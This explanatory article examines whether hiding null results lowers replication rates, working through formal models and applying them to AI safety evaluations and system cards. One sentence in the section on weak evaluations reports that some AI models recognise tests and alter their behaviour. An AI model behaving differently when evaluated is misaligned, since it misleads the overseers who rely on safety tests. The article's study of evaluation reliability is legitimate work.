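# Does selective publication lower the replication rate? The statistical argument and what it means for AI safety evaluations

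## The replication rate, unpublished results and AI safety evaluations

Selective publication means publishing or withholding a study because of its result. In many sciences, the unpublished studies are mostly those that found nothing, and researchers widely blame this for the large share of published results that fail to reappear when other teams repeat the experiments. Yet several formal models imply that withholding these studies need not change the replication rate, the usual measure of how often results reappear. The question now also applies to AI safety evaluations. AI companies and outside evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour and publish some of what they find, and a company about to release a model often hopes the tests will find nothing.

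### Significance, power and the base rate

In a trial of a drug meant to lower blood pressure, researchers estimate the drug's effect by comparing patients who took it with patients who did not. Chance differences between the two groups will push the estimate away from zero even if the drug does nothing. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the drug had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In most large studies, this means that the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Any other result is called a null result. It may mean that the drug does nothing or that the trial was too small to show what the drug does.

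Now suppose that researchers run 1,000 such trials, each on a different drug, and that 200 of the drugs work. The base rate, the share of tested hypotheses that are true, is then 20%. Suppose also that each trial has a power of 60%, meaning that if the drug works, the trial has a 60% chance of a significant result. On average the results would come out like this:

| | Significant | Null | Total |
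|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Drug does nothing | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All trials | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The 40 false positives are 5% of the 800 useless drugs, as the convention allows, but they make up a quarter of all significant results because useless drugs are so much more common than working ones. If half the drugs worked, only 25 of the 325 significant results would be false positives. The null column also contains errors, since it includes 80 working drugs.

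### What the replication rate counts

Suppose other teams repeat the 160 significant trials on new patients, with the same number of patients in each. Seventy-two of the 120 working drugs give a significant result again. About two of the 40 useless drugs also do, but one of those two results will point the opposite way from the first trial. That leaves 73 successes in 160 attempts, or 46%.

This share is the replication rate: the share of originally significant results that are again significant, with the same sign, when researchers repeat the study on new data. The economist Patrick Vu (2022), in *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?*, gives it a formal definition. Write z for the original estimate divided by its standard error, and z′ for the same ratio in the repeat. The expected replication rate is then

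Pr( |z′| ≥ 1.96 and z′ has the same sign as z, given that |z| ≥ 1.96 ).

The condition after "given" keeps null results out of the denominator. In the example, the denominator is 160 rather than 1,000, and repeating one of the 840 null trials would change neither the numerator nor the denominator. Replication projects sometimes repeat null results but, as Vu points out, exclude them when calculating the rate. Reported rates range from 36% in a large psychology project to 61% in one on experimental economics.

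A failed replication is weaker evidence against the original finding than it may seem. In the example, 48 of the 87 failures concern drugs that work. A p-value of 0.05 also doesn't mean that a result has a 95% chance of replicating. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated that a result with exactly that p-value would reappear in 10% to 25% of repeats of the same size, depending on the field. They do not conclude that the other results are false. Chance has often inflated an estimate that only just reaches significance, so the true effect tends to be smaller than the estimate (statisticians call this the winner's curse) and a second study of the same size will often miss it.

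The replication rate also depends on the replicators' sample size. Vu and Faridani calculate that the sample sizes in three large replication projects raised the estimated rates by 30 to 36% compared with replications at the original sample sizes. So two literatures of equal quality can have different replication rates just because one set of replicators could afford larger samples.

### The file drawer

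The example assumes that all 1,000 results are visible, but in practice many of the 840 null results would never be published. Some researchers lose interest in a trial that found nothing, others don't submit it because they expect a rejection, and some editors do reject it. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal (1979), gave this problem its common name. Other researchers had already suspected that published studies were a biased sample of the studies carried out, and Rosenthal cites several of them, including Sterling (1959). In 1975 another psychologist, Greenwald, wrote that the publication system in parts of behavioural science could be seen as "a device for systematically generating and propagating anecdotal information" (quoted in the textbook chapter *Can you trust the published literature?*).

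Rosenthal described an "extreme view" in which journals hold the 5% of studies that are false positives and file drawers hold the other 95%. In the example, this would mean that all 1,000 drugs are useless, 50 trials are significant by chance and are published, and 950 stay in the drawer. Rosenthal wanted to bound the damage by calculating how many hidden null results it would take to overturn a published conclusion, and he did not claim that any field was in this state. But the extreme view has shaped how people think about failed replications. It makes two separate assumptions, that every hypothesis tested is false and that every null result stays hidden. Nearly all the published results in such a field would fail to replicate, and the later dispute is largely about which of the two assumptions would be responsible.

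### The disagreement

*1,500 scientists lift the lid on reproducibility* (Baker, 2016) reports a survey by the journal *Nature* of 1,576 researchers. More than 60% said that selective reporting always or often contributes to problems in reproducing research, and more than 60% said the same of pressure to publish. Fewer said so of any other factor. The survey went to *Nature* readers, and its advertisements described it as being about reproducibility, so it probably attracted people who already took the problem seriously. It also measured opinions about the causes rather than the causes themselves.

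"Selective reporting" can also mean either leaving a whole study unpublished or publishing a study without the analyses that did not work. Cobey, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research*, asked about the two separately in a follow-up survey of 1,630 biomedical researchers. In their survey, 55% said that selective publication of entire studies always or very often contributes to irreproducible research, compared with 48% for selective reporting within the published literature and 62% for pressure to publish. Only 7% of the people they contacted took part, so small gaps between these figures deserve little weight, but respondents blamed unpublished studies at least as often as unreported analyses.

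The belief also appears in the research literature. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examines about 100,000 political science articles and lists the harms that follow when significant results are easier to publish. One is that published studies are "less likely to be replicable".

Vu, by contrast, argues that the replication rate does not depend on how often null results get published, because its denominator excludes them. Vu and Faridani extend the claim to any fixed p-value, so that among published results with p = 0.03, for example, the expected share that replicates is the same whether researchers publish all of their null results or only a few. Neither paper denies that publication bias exists or does harm. Berinsky, Druckman and Yamamoto (2020), in *Publication Biases in Replication Studies*, model the publication of a study and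 its replication together. They conclude that the biases they find jointly raise the number of false positives in a literature, which is easy to confuse with the replication rate but is a different quantity.

The two camps may mean different things by selection. Briggs and colleagues use the term for anything that favours significant results, including researchers trying one analysis after another until something works. Vu's model covers only selection between studies, in which each study is published or withheld on its own result, whatever other studies found. Selection among attempts occurs when someone tries one question several times and reports only a favourable attempt. It includes p-hacking, which means trying several analyses, measures or samples until one gives a significant result. Vu acknowledges that a bias against null results may tempt researchers into such manipulation.

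### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has a dangerous ability or behaves harmfully. To test for a dangerous ability, evaluators might give a model hacking tasks and count how many it completes. They might test its behaviour by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it fulfils.

Developers run many of these tests themselves and report them in a system card, a document that describes a model and its evaluations at release. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with tighter safeguards in Fable and looser ones in Mythos. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, and outside testers such as the nonprofit METR contributed others. The company compares the model with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully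 help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Evaluation results also appear in research papers, on public leaderboards and on company blogs. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results from AI evaluations of all kinds, including safety tests. They found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard set of test items). The public record is also not a fair sample of the tests people run. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, warns against treating either academic papers on attacks or developers' own safety reports as an unbiased census. People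 disagree about exactly what the developers and their testers leave out.

### Four ways to repeat an evaluation

Repeating a drug trial means one fairly definite thing. With an AI evaluation it can mean at least four.

An evaluator can run the same test items on the same model again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the score will vary a little, and the repeat shows by how much. It is harder to make sure that the model is the same. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that one product name can cover changes to the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds), the developer's instructions, and the filters and tools. Repeating a test therefore requires the date, the exact version and the settings that govern how the model generates text. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their collection lacked at least one of the basic facts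 needed to reproduce them. Developers also often test a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, so repeating the test on the public product would test something else.

Testing the same model on new items of the same kind is the closest equivalent to testing new patients. It shows whether the score reflects a general ability or only performance on the particular questions in the first test, some of which may have been in the model's training data.

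An evaluator can also test the same model with different elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training used to bring out what a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task when it can only write text may complete it when it can run code and try again. If better elicitation brings out a dangerous ability, the earlier score may have been accurate for its set-up but still a poor guide to what a determined user could achieve.

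The last possibility is to give the test to a later version of the model, which is very common because new versions are released so often. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company applied the same threshold to Mythos 5.1 in September, and by 9 November it had released the next version, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) records. If a later version crosses a threshold that an earlier one did not, that is not evidence that the earlier test was wrong. Fresh runs and new items on an unchanged model are replications in roughly the scientific sense, whereas testing with a new elicitation method or on a new model addresses a new question.

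### Translating "null" and "weak"

Many safety evaluations involve no significance test. The evaluator compares a score with a threshold and draws a conclusion, often using considerable judgment. The terms used to discuss replication still have counterparts here. A finding of danger, where the score reaches the threshold, corresponds to a significant result. A finding of no danger corresponds to a null result and is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may lack the ability or the test may have been too weak to reveal it. The base rate is the share of tested systems that have the hazard.

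The statistical argument doesn't carry over exactly to AI safety evaluations, because a significance test fixes the rate of false positives in advance, conventionally at 5%, and a score threshold does not. How often a threshold gives the wrong result depends on where the evaluator sets it and how close the model's real ability is to it.

Statistical power applies more directly to safety evaluations. Suppose a model can complete 55% of all tasks of some dangerous kind, and the threshold is 50%. On a test of 20 such tasks picked at random, the model has about a one-in-four chance of scoring below the threshold and passing as safe. On a test of 200 tasks, the chance drops to about 7%. Samples in this field can be very small. *EvalSafetyGap* includes an audit with a sample of ten, and its estimate of how a model's capability relates to the success of attacks on it was too imprecise to show whether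 the relation was positive, negative or absent.

Adding tasks will not fix every weak test, though. Poor elicitation lowers the score on every task, and a model's ability to recognise a test may do the same. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release carried by AAP, reports that some models can now distinguish evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. A safety evaluation is therefore weak if it would probably miss an existing hazard, whether because it has too few tasks, because elicitation is poor or because the model recognises the test.

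Some results fit neither category. In one test in the September system card, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models and because the targets were simulated people. Researchers rarely call a result with p = 0.04 inconclusive in a journal article. Anyone calculating a replication rate for safety evaluations has to decide how to treat such cases. This decision matters because a rate defined as in the sciences would count only findings of danger. Its denominator would exclude findings of no danger, which a developer usually has the most reason to publish, along with the null results.

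## Why hiding null results can leave the replication rate unchanged

Suppose that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. Their studies have a power of 50%, and 5% of the studies of false hypotheses reach significance by chance. The researchers end up with 100 true positives, 40 false positives and 860 null results. Other teams then repeat the 140 significant studies with larger samples, which raise the power to 90%. They test only for an effect in the original direction, at the 5% level, and on average they confirm 90 of the true positives and two of the false ones. The replication rate is 92 out of 140, or 66%. (With the two-sided test of the drug example, one false positive would get through instead of two, and the rate would be 65%.)

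None of this arithmetic used the 860 null results. The table shows what happens if researchers publish all of them, a tenth of them or none.

| | All null results published | A tenth published | None published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published studies | 1,000 | 226 | 140 |
| Published significant results | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Successful repeats | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Replication rate | 66% | 66% | 66% |
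| False positives as a share of published studies | 4% | 18% | 29% |
| Significant results as a share of published studies of false hypotheses | 5% | 34% | 100% |

Hiding null results makes a randomly chosen published study about seven times as likely to be a false positive, as the last two rows show. But researchers calculate a replication rate from the significant results only, and each column has the same 140 of those. The rate would also stay at 66% if editors rejected a random half of the significant results, because 70 would be published and 46 of them would replicate.

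The same kind of count shows that the false hypotheses in Rosenthal's extreme view, not the full file drawers, would produce the failed replications. If all 1,000 hypotheses are false, 50 studies reach significance and two or three of the repeats succeed, for a rate of 5%. Publishing the 950 null results as well would leave the rate at 5%. If all 1,000 hypotheses are true and researchers still hide the 500 null results, the 500 significant results they publish replicate at a rate of 90%.

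### A model with two rounds of publication

Druckman, Berinsky and Yamamoto (2019) turned this kind of count into a general model in their working paper, *Why Replications Do Not Fix the Reproducibility Crisis*. The published version followed in 2020, with the formula and its proof in a supplement.

A team tests a hypothesis and gets either a significant or a null result. A significant result is published with probability p₁ and a null result with probability p₀, and the file drawer is the gap between the two. Another team then repeats every published study, but the replication counts only if it is published too. Both probabilities depend on the result, not on whether the hypothesis is true. Berinsky and colleagues consider this plausible because the people who decide on publication cannot observe the truth directly.

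Write b for the base rate, w₁ and w₂ for the power of the original study and of the repeat, and α₁ and α₂ for their false positive rates. Of all the studies carried out, a share b·w₁·p₁ are published true positives and a share (1 − b)·α₁·p₁ are published false positives. If every repeat gets published, the replication rate R is

R = [ b·w₁·w₂ + (1 − b)·α₁·α₂ ] ÷ [ b·w₁ + (1 − b)·α₁ ].

The probability p₁ cancels because it multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator. The formula doesn't include p₀ because no original null results are counted. For the 1,000 hypotheses, the formula gives 0.092 ÷ 0.140, which is again 66%.

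Berinsky and colleagues explain the result by noting that the file drawer leaves true and false positives equally over-represented among published studies. When all 860 null results go unpublished, false positives rise from 4% to 29% of published studies, and true positives rise from 10% to 71%. Both shares grow by the same factor of about seven, so there are still five true positives for every two false ones. People who blame the file drawer for failed replications usually notice the growth in false positives but overlook the equal growth in true ones.

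The quantities left in the formula can change the rate a lot. If only 5% of the hypotheses were true instead of 20%, the rate in the example would fall from 66% to 34%. If the original studies had a power of 20% instead of 50%, it would fall to about 48%, and if the repeats had a power of 50% instead of 90%, it would fall to 37%. Berinsky and colleagues note that a field with weak studies or few true hypotheses can easily have a rate of 20% or lower without any publication bias. The team behind the psychology project with the 36% rate had named publication bias among the likely causes, but Berinsky and colleagues argue that the formula "casts serious doubt that low reproducibility stems, at all, from the file drawer problem".

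Their full formula also includes the chance that the repeat itself gets published, which does affect the rate. If successful repeats are easier to publish than failed ones, the published replication rate is too high. The large replication projects avoid this problem because they report every repeat.

### Vu's proof

In the two-round model an effect either exists or doesn't, whereas real effects come in all sizes. Vu builds on a model by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy that allows for this. It has five stages:

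1. Researchers take up a question with a true effect θ, using a design with a standard error σ. Different questions can have any mix of true effects and standard errors.
2. They obtain an estimate x, which varies normally around θ with standard deviation σ.
3. The study reaches publication with a probability that depends only on x/σ. Call this probability p_sig if the result is significant and p_insig if it is null. It covers both the researchers' decision to submit and the journal's decision to accept.
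4. Replicators choose published studies to repeat. Among the significant ones, they choose at random.
5. They obtain a new estimate, which varies normally around the same θ. Its standard error σ_r depends on the sample size they choose.

Vu's Proposition 1 is that the expected replication rate depends on p_sig but not on p_insig.

The proof begins with a single study. Count the true effect as positive, and let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. If the original estimate was also positive, the repeat succeeds with probability

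1 − Φ(1.96 − θ/σ_r).

If the original estimate had the wrong sign, the minus in front of θ/σ_r becomes a plus, and the replication is very unlikely to succeed. Neither version of the formula includes a publication probability, because the replication uses new data and its outcome does not depend on how the original study came to be published.

The expected replication rate is the average of these chances over all the studies that are significant, published and chosen for a repeat. Selective publication can therefore change the rate only by changing the mix of studies in that group. Bayes' rule gives the mix. Within the group, the density of studies with a particular x, σ and θ is

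Among published significant studies, the density of studies with estimate x and standard error σ equals their density among all significant studies, published or not, multiplied by p_sig(x/σ) and divided by the average of p_sig over all significant studies, where p_sig(x/σ) is the probability that a significant study with that ratio of estimate to standard error is published.

Because the replicators choose at random, their choice contributes only a factor of one. The expression does not contain p_insig, so changing p_insig cannot change the mix or the rate.

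If editors treat all significant results alike, p_sig is constant and the first bracket equals one. The published significant studies are then a representative sample of all the significant studies researchers carried out. If editors prefer a p-value of 0.001 to one of 0.04, the first bracket varies from study to study and the replication rate can change, so the proposition covers only the hiding of null results. Vu also assumes that researchers would carry out and report the same studies whatever the journals' policy.

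### Three publication regimes

Vu illustrates the proposition with many independent studies of one drug. The true effect is 2.5 and every study has a standard error of 1, so about 70% of them reach significance. Vu then simulates three very different publication regimes, including an unrealistic one in which journals prefer null results.

| | Everything published | Only significant results published | Null results five times as likely to be published |
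|---|---|---|---|
| Average published estimate | 2.50 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| Bias of published estimates | 0.00 | 0.49 | −0.63 |
| Average published estimate, significant results only | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Average replication estimate | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Probability of replication | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The average of the published estimates of the drug's effect would be accurate under the first regime, too high under the second and too low under the third. A reader could not tell from the replication rate which regime applied.

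The replicators in this simulation aim for a power of 90% and get 77%. They follow the usual rule of choosing a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original estimate, which requires a standard error equal to that estimate divided by 3.24. An original estimate of 2.99 gives a standard error of 0.92, but the true effect is only 2.5, so the repeat has a 77% chance of detecting it. Publishing the null results would not raise their power, because they plan each repeat around a single significant study.

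Vu published a revised version of the paper in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2024, with a new title and a different emphasis. In the manuscript of that version, *Why Are Replication Rates So Low?* (Vu, 2023), Proposition 1 is now about sample sizes. Replicators who follow the usual rule and aim for at least 83% power should expect a replication rate below their target, whether or not journals select on significance. This holds even if the original estimates are right on average, because overestimates lower power more than underestimates raise it. Suppose the target is 90% power and the true effect is 2.5. An original estimate of 2 leads to a replication with 98% power, and an original estimate of 3 leads to one with 77%, for an average of about 88%.

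Vu now gives the claim about null results only one paragraph of the main text but has not weakened it, calling the replication rate "completely insensitive to selective publication against null results". The proof, now in an appendix, is more general and covers any measure that uses only significant original results and their repeats, such as the average ratio of the replication estimate to the original one. If effects shrink by half when other teams repeat significant studies, readers cannot tell from the shrinkage how many null results are missing. Vu also credits Andrews and Kasy with earlier examples in which the replication rate could take almost any value, however selective publication was.

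### Results with the same p-value

Vu and Faridani prove a related theorem for single p-values. They consider repeats of the same size as the original study and measure every true effect in units of the study's standard error. Call the true effect in these units z, and let π(z) describe how common each value is among all the studies in a field, counting positive and negative effects symmetrically. Let c be the test statistic that corresponds to the p-value in question, for example 1.96 for p = 0.05. The chance that a published result with this p-value replicates is then

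r(p) = ∫ [1 − Φ(1.96 − z)] φ(c − z) π(z) dz ÷ ∫ φ(c − z) π(z) dz,

where φ is the standard normal density. The square bracket is the power of a same-sized repeat when the true effect is z. The other two factors weight each z by how common it is and by how readily it produces the observed p-value. The formula is thus an average of power over all the true effects that could lie behind the result, and it contains no publication probability.

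Suppose two studies both report p = 0.03. One measured a large effect and had ordinary luck, and the other measured a tiny effect and had very good luck. An editor who goes by the p-value is equally likely to publish either. Selective publication therefore changes the ratio of p = 0.03 results to p = 0.3 results in print, but not the proportion of lucky studies among those with p = 0.03.

The theorem assumes that the chance of publication depends only on the estimate relative to its standard error, and that it is the same for positive and negative estimates of equal size. Vu and Faridani consider this symmetry natural for a literature that covers many different questions, where the sign of one study's estimate is unrelated to the sign of the next. It is less natural for a set of trials in which every sponsor hopes for a positive estimate. They also assume that every result has some chance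 of publication. If journals never published results with p = 0.3, there would be no such published results to replicate, but the replication rate for results with p = 0.03 would not change.

This theorem goes further than Proposition 1 in one respect, because even a preference for very small p-values doesn't change the replication rate at a fixed p-value. Such a preference can still change the overall rate, which is an average over many p-values. Vu and Faridani estimate that a result in experimental economics has a 25% chance of replicating if its p-value is 0.05 and a 40% chance if it is 0.01. A journal with equal numbers of both would have an expected replication rate of about 33%. If its editors started rejecting most of the results at 0.05, the rate would rise towards 40% without any individual finding becoming more reliable.

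### Are inflated estimates to blame?

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects that selective publication causes failed replications by inflating the published effects. In his account, journals that print only significant results publish many estimates that are too large by chance. Replicators who plan for effects of that size use samples that are too small, and their replications fail.

Publishing every result would not remove the winner's curse, which leads replicators to choose samples that are too small. According to Vu's Proposition 2, significant estimates of any given true effect exceed it on average, whether or not null results are published. In the drug simulation, they average 2.99 even when every study is published. The inflation comes from looking only at significant results, as anyone calculating a replication rate does by definition. Similarly, if a teacher retests the ten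 best students in a class, their average will drop because some of them were lucky the first time, and this happens whether or not the teacher posted the other students' marks.

Restricting attention to significant results can also raise the replication rate, because it picks out true hypotheses and large effects, which are easier to replicate. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, 20% of all hypotheses are true, compared with 71% of those with a significant result. If the replicators had repeated all 1,000 studies, about 22% of the repeats would have been significant in the original direction, compared with 66% when they repeated only the significant studies. Vu therefore regards the net effect on the replication rate as ambiguous, and in models fitted to economics and psychology it was small.

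The objection is stronger when several teams have studied the same question and the replicators use all of their results. Suppose that in the drug simulation the replicators averaged every published estimate before choosing a sample size. With everything published, they would plan for an effect of 2.50 and reach their 90% power. With the null results hidden, they would plan for 2.99, choose samples that are too small, and reach only 77%, so hiding null results would lower the replication rate. This doesn't happen in Vu's model because the replicators plan from one original estimate at a time, as the teams in the psychology and economics projects did.

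### Measures that respond to hidden null results

Vu also simulated what would happen if journals became more willing to publish null results. The simulations use models fitted to experimental economics and psychology. All significant results appear in print, and the probability of publishing a null result rises step by step from very low to certain. Vu tracked the replication rate and two other measures:

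- Mean bias is the average difference between the published estimates and the true effects.
- Coverage is the share of published 95% confidence intervals that contain the true effect. Such an interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and without selection 95% of them should contain the truth.

The replication rate stayed flat as more null results were published, but mean bias fell from a high level towards zero and coverage rose from a low level towards 95%. The first few null results changed bias and coverage the most.

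The 1,000 hypotheses behave the same way. A power of 50% means each true effect is about 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is enough to calculate both measures.

| | All null results published | A tenth published | None published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication rate | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Mean bias, in standard errors | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Coverage | 95% | 80% | 68% |

Hiding null results lowers coverage. The interval around a false positive never contains the true effect, which is zero, and the literature in every column includes 40 of these misses. Of the 860 intervals from null results, 855 contain the true effect, so when researchers hide the null results, the misses become a much larger share of what remains. Publishing just a tenth of the null results raises coverage from 68% to 80%.

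Some journals now accept papers before the results are known, others specialise in null findings, and there have been cash incentives for publishing them. If one of these reforms got every null result published and changed nothing else, the bias in the literature would disappear but the replication rate would not change. An editor who judged the reform by the replication rate would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

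Adding null results to the current replication rate would not solve the problem. Vu points out that a replication counts as a success only if it is significant, which makes no sense as a test of a study that correctly found no effect. A more promising measure counts a replication as a success if its estimate falls within the range predicted from the original estimate, given the chance error in both studies. This works for both significant and null results, and Vu found in simulations that it may be a useful alternative for judging efforts to reduce selective publication when both are included.

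## When selection does lower the replication rate

In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, hiding the null results left the replication rate at 66%. Each team tested its hypothesis once and then either published the result or didn't. Real researchers often try again after a failure and publish only when some version of the experiment works.

### Repeated attempts at one question

Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, modelled this selection among attempts. A researcher runs up to k experiments on one hypothesis, stops at the first significant result and reports only that experiment. If all k experiments fail, the researcher abandons the hypothesis and reports nothing. (Reporting only the best of several test scores for an AI model is selection of the same kind.)

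A false hypothesis has a 95% chance of failing each test, so the chance that it fails k tests in a row is 0.95ᵏ. In all other cases it produces a false positive. The same reasoning applies to a true hypothesis, which fails each test with a probability of one minus the power. If one experiment has a false positive rate of α₁ and a power of w₁, the chances of at least one significant result are

α* = 1 − (1 − α₁)ᵏ for a false hypothesis and

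w* = 1 − (1 − w₁)ᵏ for a true one.

The replication rate then follows from the same formula that Berinsky and colleagues use, with α* and w* in place of α₁ and w₁.

Suppose the researchers in the example allow themselves five attempts at each hypothesis. Of the 200 true hypotheses, 97% reach significance at least once, which gives 194 true positives instead of 100. Of the 800 false hypotheses, 23% reach it, which gives 181 false positives instead of 40. Other teams repeat these 375 results with a power of 90% and confirm 174 of the true positives and nine of the false ones. The replication rate is 183 out of 375, or 49%.

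The table gives the rate for other numbers of attempts and for weaker and stronger original studies. The base rate is 20% throughout.

| Maximum attempts | False positive rate | Replication rate, power 20% | Replication rate, power 50% | Replication rate, power 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% | 66% | 75% |
| 2 | 10% | 46% | 61% | 66% |
| 3 | 14% | 44% | 56% | 59% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 49% | 50% |
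| 8 | 34% | 37% | 41% | 41% |
| 20 | 64% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

With a power of 20%, five attempts lower the replication rate only from 48% to 41%, because each extra attempt also gives a true hypothesis another chance to succeed. Ulrich and Miller call this effect power inflation. Five attempts multiply the false positive rate by 4.5, but they also raise the power from 20% to 67%, which offsets most of the harm. A power of 90% has almost no room to rise, so little offsets the extra false positives. Retrying therefore lowers the replication rate most in fields with high-powered studies and few true hypotheses.

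The replication rate falls because researchers stop when they succeed, not because they leave failed attempts unpublished. If they published every failed attempt as well, there would still be 375 significant results, and 183 of them would still replicate. Researchers run about two experiments on average on a true hypothesis before they stop, but 4.5 on a false one. As a result, only about 10% of all the experiments test a true hypothesis, although 20% of the hypotheses are true. If researchers instead ran exactly five experiments on every hypothesis and published each significant one, the rate would be 66% again. Publishing the failures would still help readers, who could see that a success came after four failed attempts.

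### Why Ulrich and Miller blame the base rate

Ulrich and Miller conclude that p-hacking is probably not a major cause of low replication rates and that a low base rate is. With repeats at 90% power, the base rate alone can move the replication rate anywhere between 5% and 90%, whereas retrying moves it much less:

| Base rate | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 21% |
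| 20% | 66% | 49% |
| 50% | 82% | 74% |

If they are right, a field that has to test many unlikely hypotheses, such as drug discovery, cannot raise its replication rate much by improving its methods. They cite several analyses that put the base rate in fields with low replication rates at around 10%.

Some of that evidence is partly circular. Wilson and Wixted, whose estimates Ulrich and Miller cite, inferred the base rates of cognitive and social psychology from the results of the large psychology replication project. Unaccounted-for p-hacking would make such an estimate too low. In the example, someone who observed the 49% and assumed one attempt per hypothesis would calculate a base rate of about 10% instead of the true 20%.

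The comparison also depends on how much p-hacking is plausible. Ulrich and Miller consider up to eight attempts, which they regard as a reasonable upper bound, but acknowledge that more attempts or a combination of methods would presumably do more harm. With 20 attempts, the replication rate in the example falls to 29%. With no limit, every hypothesis would eventually produce a significant result and the rate would be 22%, the same as if replicators picked hypotheses without looking at results. Nobody knows how many attempts are typical, so their argument mainly shows that p-hacking would have to be very extensive to explain most failed replications.

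They add that their figures are upper bounds because not all researchers p-hack. Even the highest estimates of the share who do are only about 50%. If 10% do, they say, the effect is a tenth as large. This is only roughly true, since p-hackers get more significant results out of each hypothesis. If p-hackers tested a tenth of the hypotheses in the example, with up to five attempts each, the replication rate would fall from 66% to 62%, about a quarter of the full drop. If they instead ran a tenth of the experiments, they would test far fewer hypotheses and the rate would fall only to about 65%.

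### Other forms of p-hacking

Ulrich and Miller modelled three other common practices and got broadly similar results:

- **Measuring several outcomes and reporting those that work.** With ten moderately correlated outcomes, the false positive rate can rise from 5% to 34%. Power rises too. The more closely the outcomes are correlated, the smaller both increases are, because each additional outcome contains less new information.
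- **Checking the data repeatedly and stopping once the result is significant.** This can raise the false positive rate to as much as 20%. It had little effect on the replication rate unless true effects were rare and the studies had high power to detect them.
- **Trying different rules for removing outliers.** In simulations, researchers tried up to five analyses of the same data. When 5% of the data really were contaminated, this sometimes raised the replication rate slightly, because removing bad data made true effects easier to see. When there were no outliers to remove, it always lowered the rate.

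A stricter significance threshold limits how much p-hacking raises the false positive rate. At a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, even eight attempts produce a false positive rate of only about 4%. Some p-hacking also involves collecting more data, which can increase power. In one comparison, researchers who ran several studies at a 1% threshold had the same overall false positive rate as researchers who ran one study at 5%, but their power was 33% instead of 23%. Ulrich and Miller still advise against p-hacking, because a reader who sees a 5% threshold will assume a 5% false positive rate.

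### Counting repeated null results as successes

The replication rate ignores null results by definition. If it also counted a null result as replicated when the repeat is null, hiding null results would lower it. In the example, 860 of the 1,000 studies found nothing. When other teams repeat them with 90% power, 722 of the 760 true negatives are null again, as are 10 of the 100 true effects that the original studies missed. Adding the 92 significant results that replicate gives 824 agreements in 1,000 repeats, or 82%. The rate falls to 73% if researchers publish only a tenth of the null results, and to 66% if they publish none.

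Selection can also raise the replication rate. If all 1,000 hypotheses were true, 500 studies would produce null results, and 450 of their repeats would contradict them by finding the effect. The replication rate would be 50% if every study were published and 90% if the null results were hidden.

Vu tested this broader definition in the models fitted to experimental economics and psychology, and found that the direction of selection's effect also depends on how replicators choose their sample sizes. The table compares two rules: the usual one, which sets the sample size to give 92% power based on the original estimate, and reusing the original sample size.

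| | With selective publication | Everything published |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, usual rule | 60.0% | 43.6% |
| Economics, original sample size | 55.5% | 78.9% |
| Psychology, usual rule | 54.1% | 47.4% |
| Psychology, original sample size | 52.6% | 80.5% |

A null result often comes with a small estimate, and the usual rule then requires a very large sample for the replication. A replication that large will often detect a small effect that the original study missed, which counts as a failed replication. In the economics model with everything published, about 39% of null results are null again under the usual rule, compared with 86% at the original sample size. The second figure is higher because two weak studies can agree by missing the same effect, not because the original studies were better. A measure of agreement can therefore reward replicators for using small samples.

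### Preferences among significant results

Vu's proof allows journals to treat some significant results differently from others, and in that case the replication rate can move in either direction.

Selective publication raises the replication rate when journals prefer very strong results. Vu simulated economics journals that publish every estimate more than three standard errors from zero, and varied the share they publish of estimates between 1.96 and three. Reducing that share from all to none raised the replication rate by more than ten percentage points. Studies with very strong results tend to have larger true effects and less inflated estimates, so replicators who plan around those estimates are more likely to choose large enough samples. This kind of selection resembles a well-known proposal to improve replicability by lowering the significance threshold for new findings to 0.005.

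Editors can lower the replication rate by preferring surprising results. They don't know whether a hypothesis is true, but they can judge whether it was plausible before the study. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 hypotheses are plausible, with a base rate of 35%, and the other 500 are surprising, with a base rate of 5%. The overall base rate is still 20%. The plausible hypotheses yield about 104 significant results, of which 77% replicate, and the surprising ones yield about 36, of which 34% replicate. If editors are equally likely to publish either kind of result, the replication rate is 66%, as before. If they are twice as likely to publish a surprising result, the rate falls to 59%.

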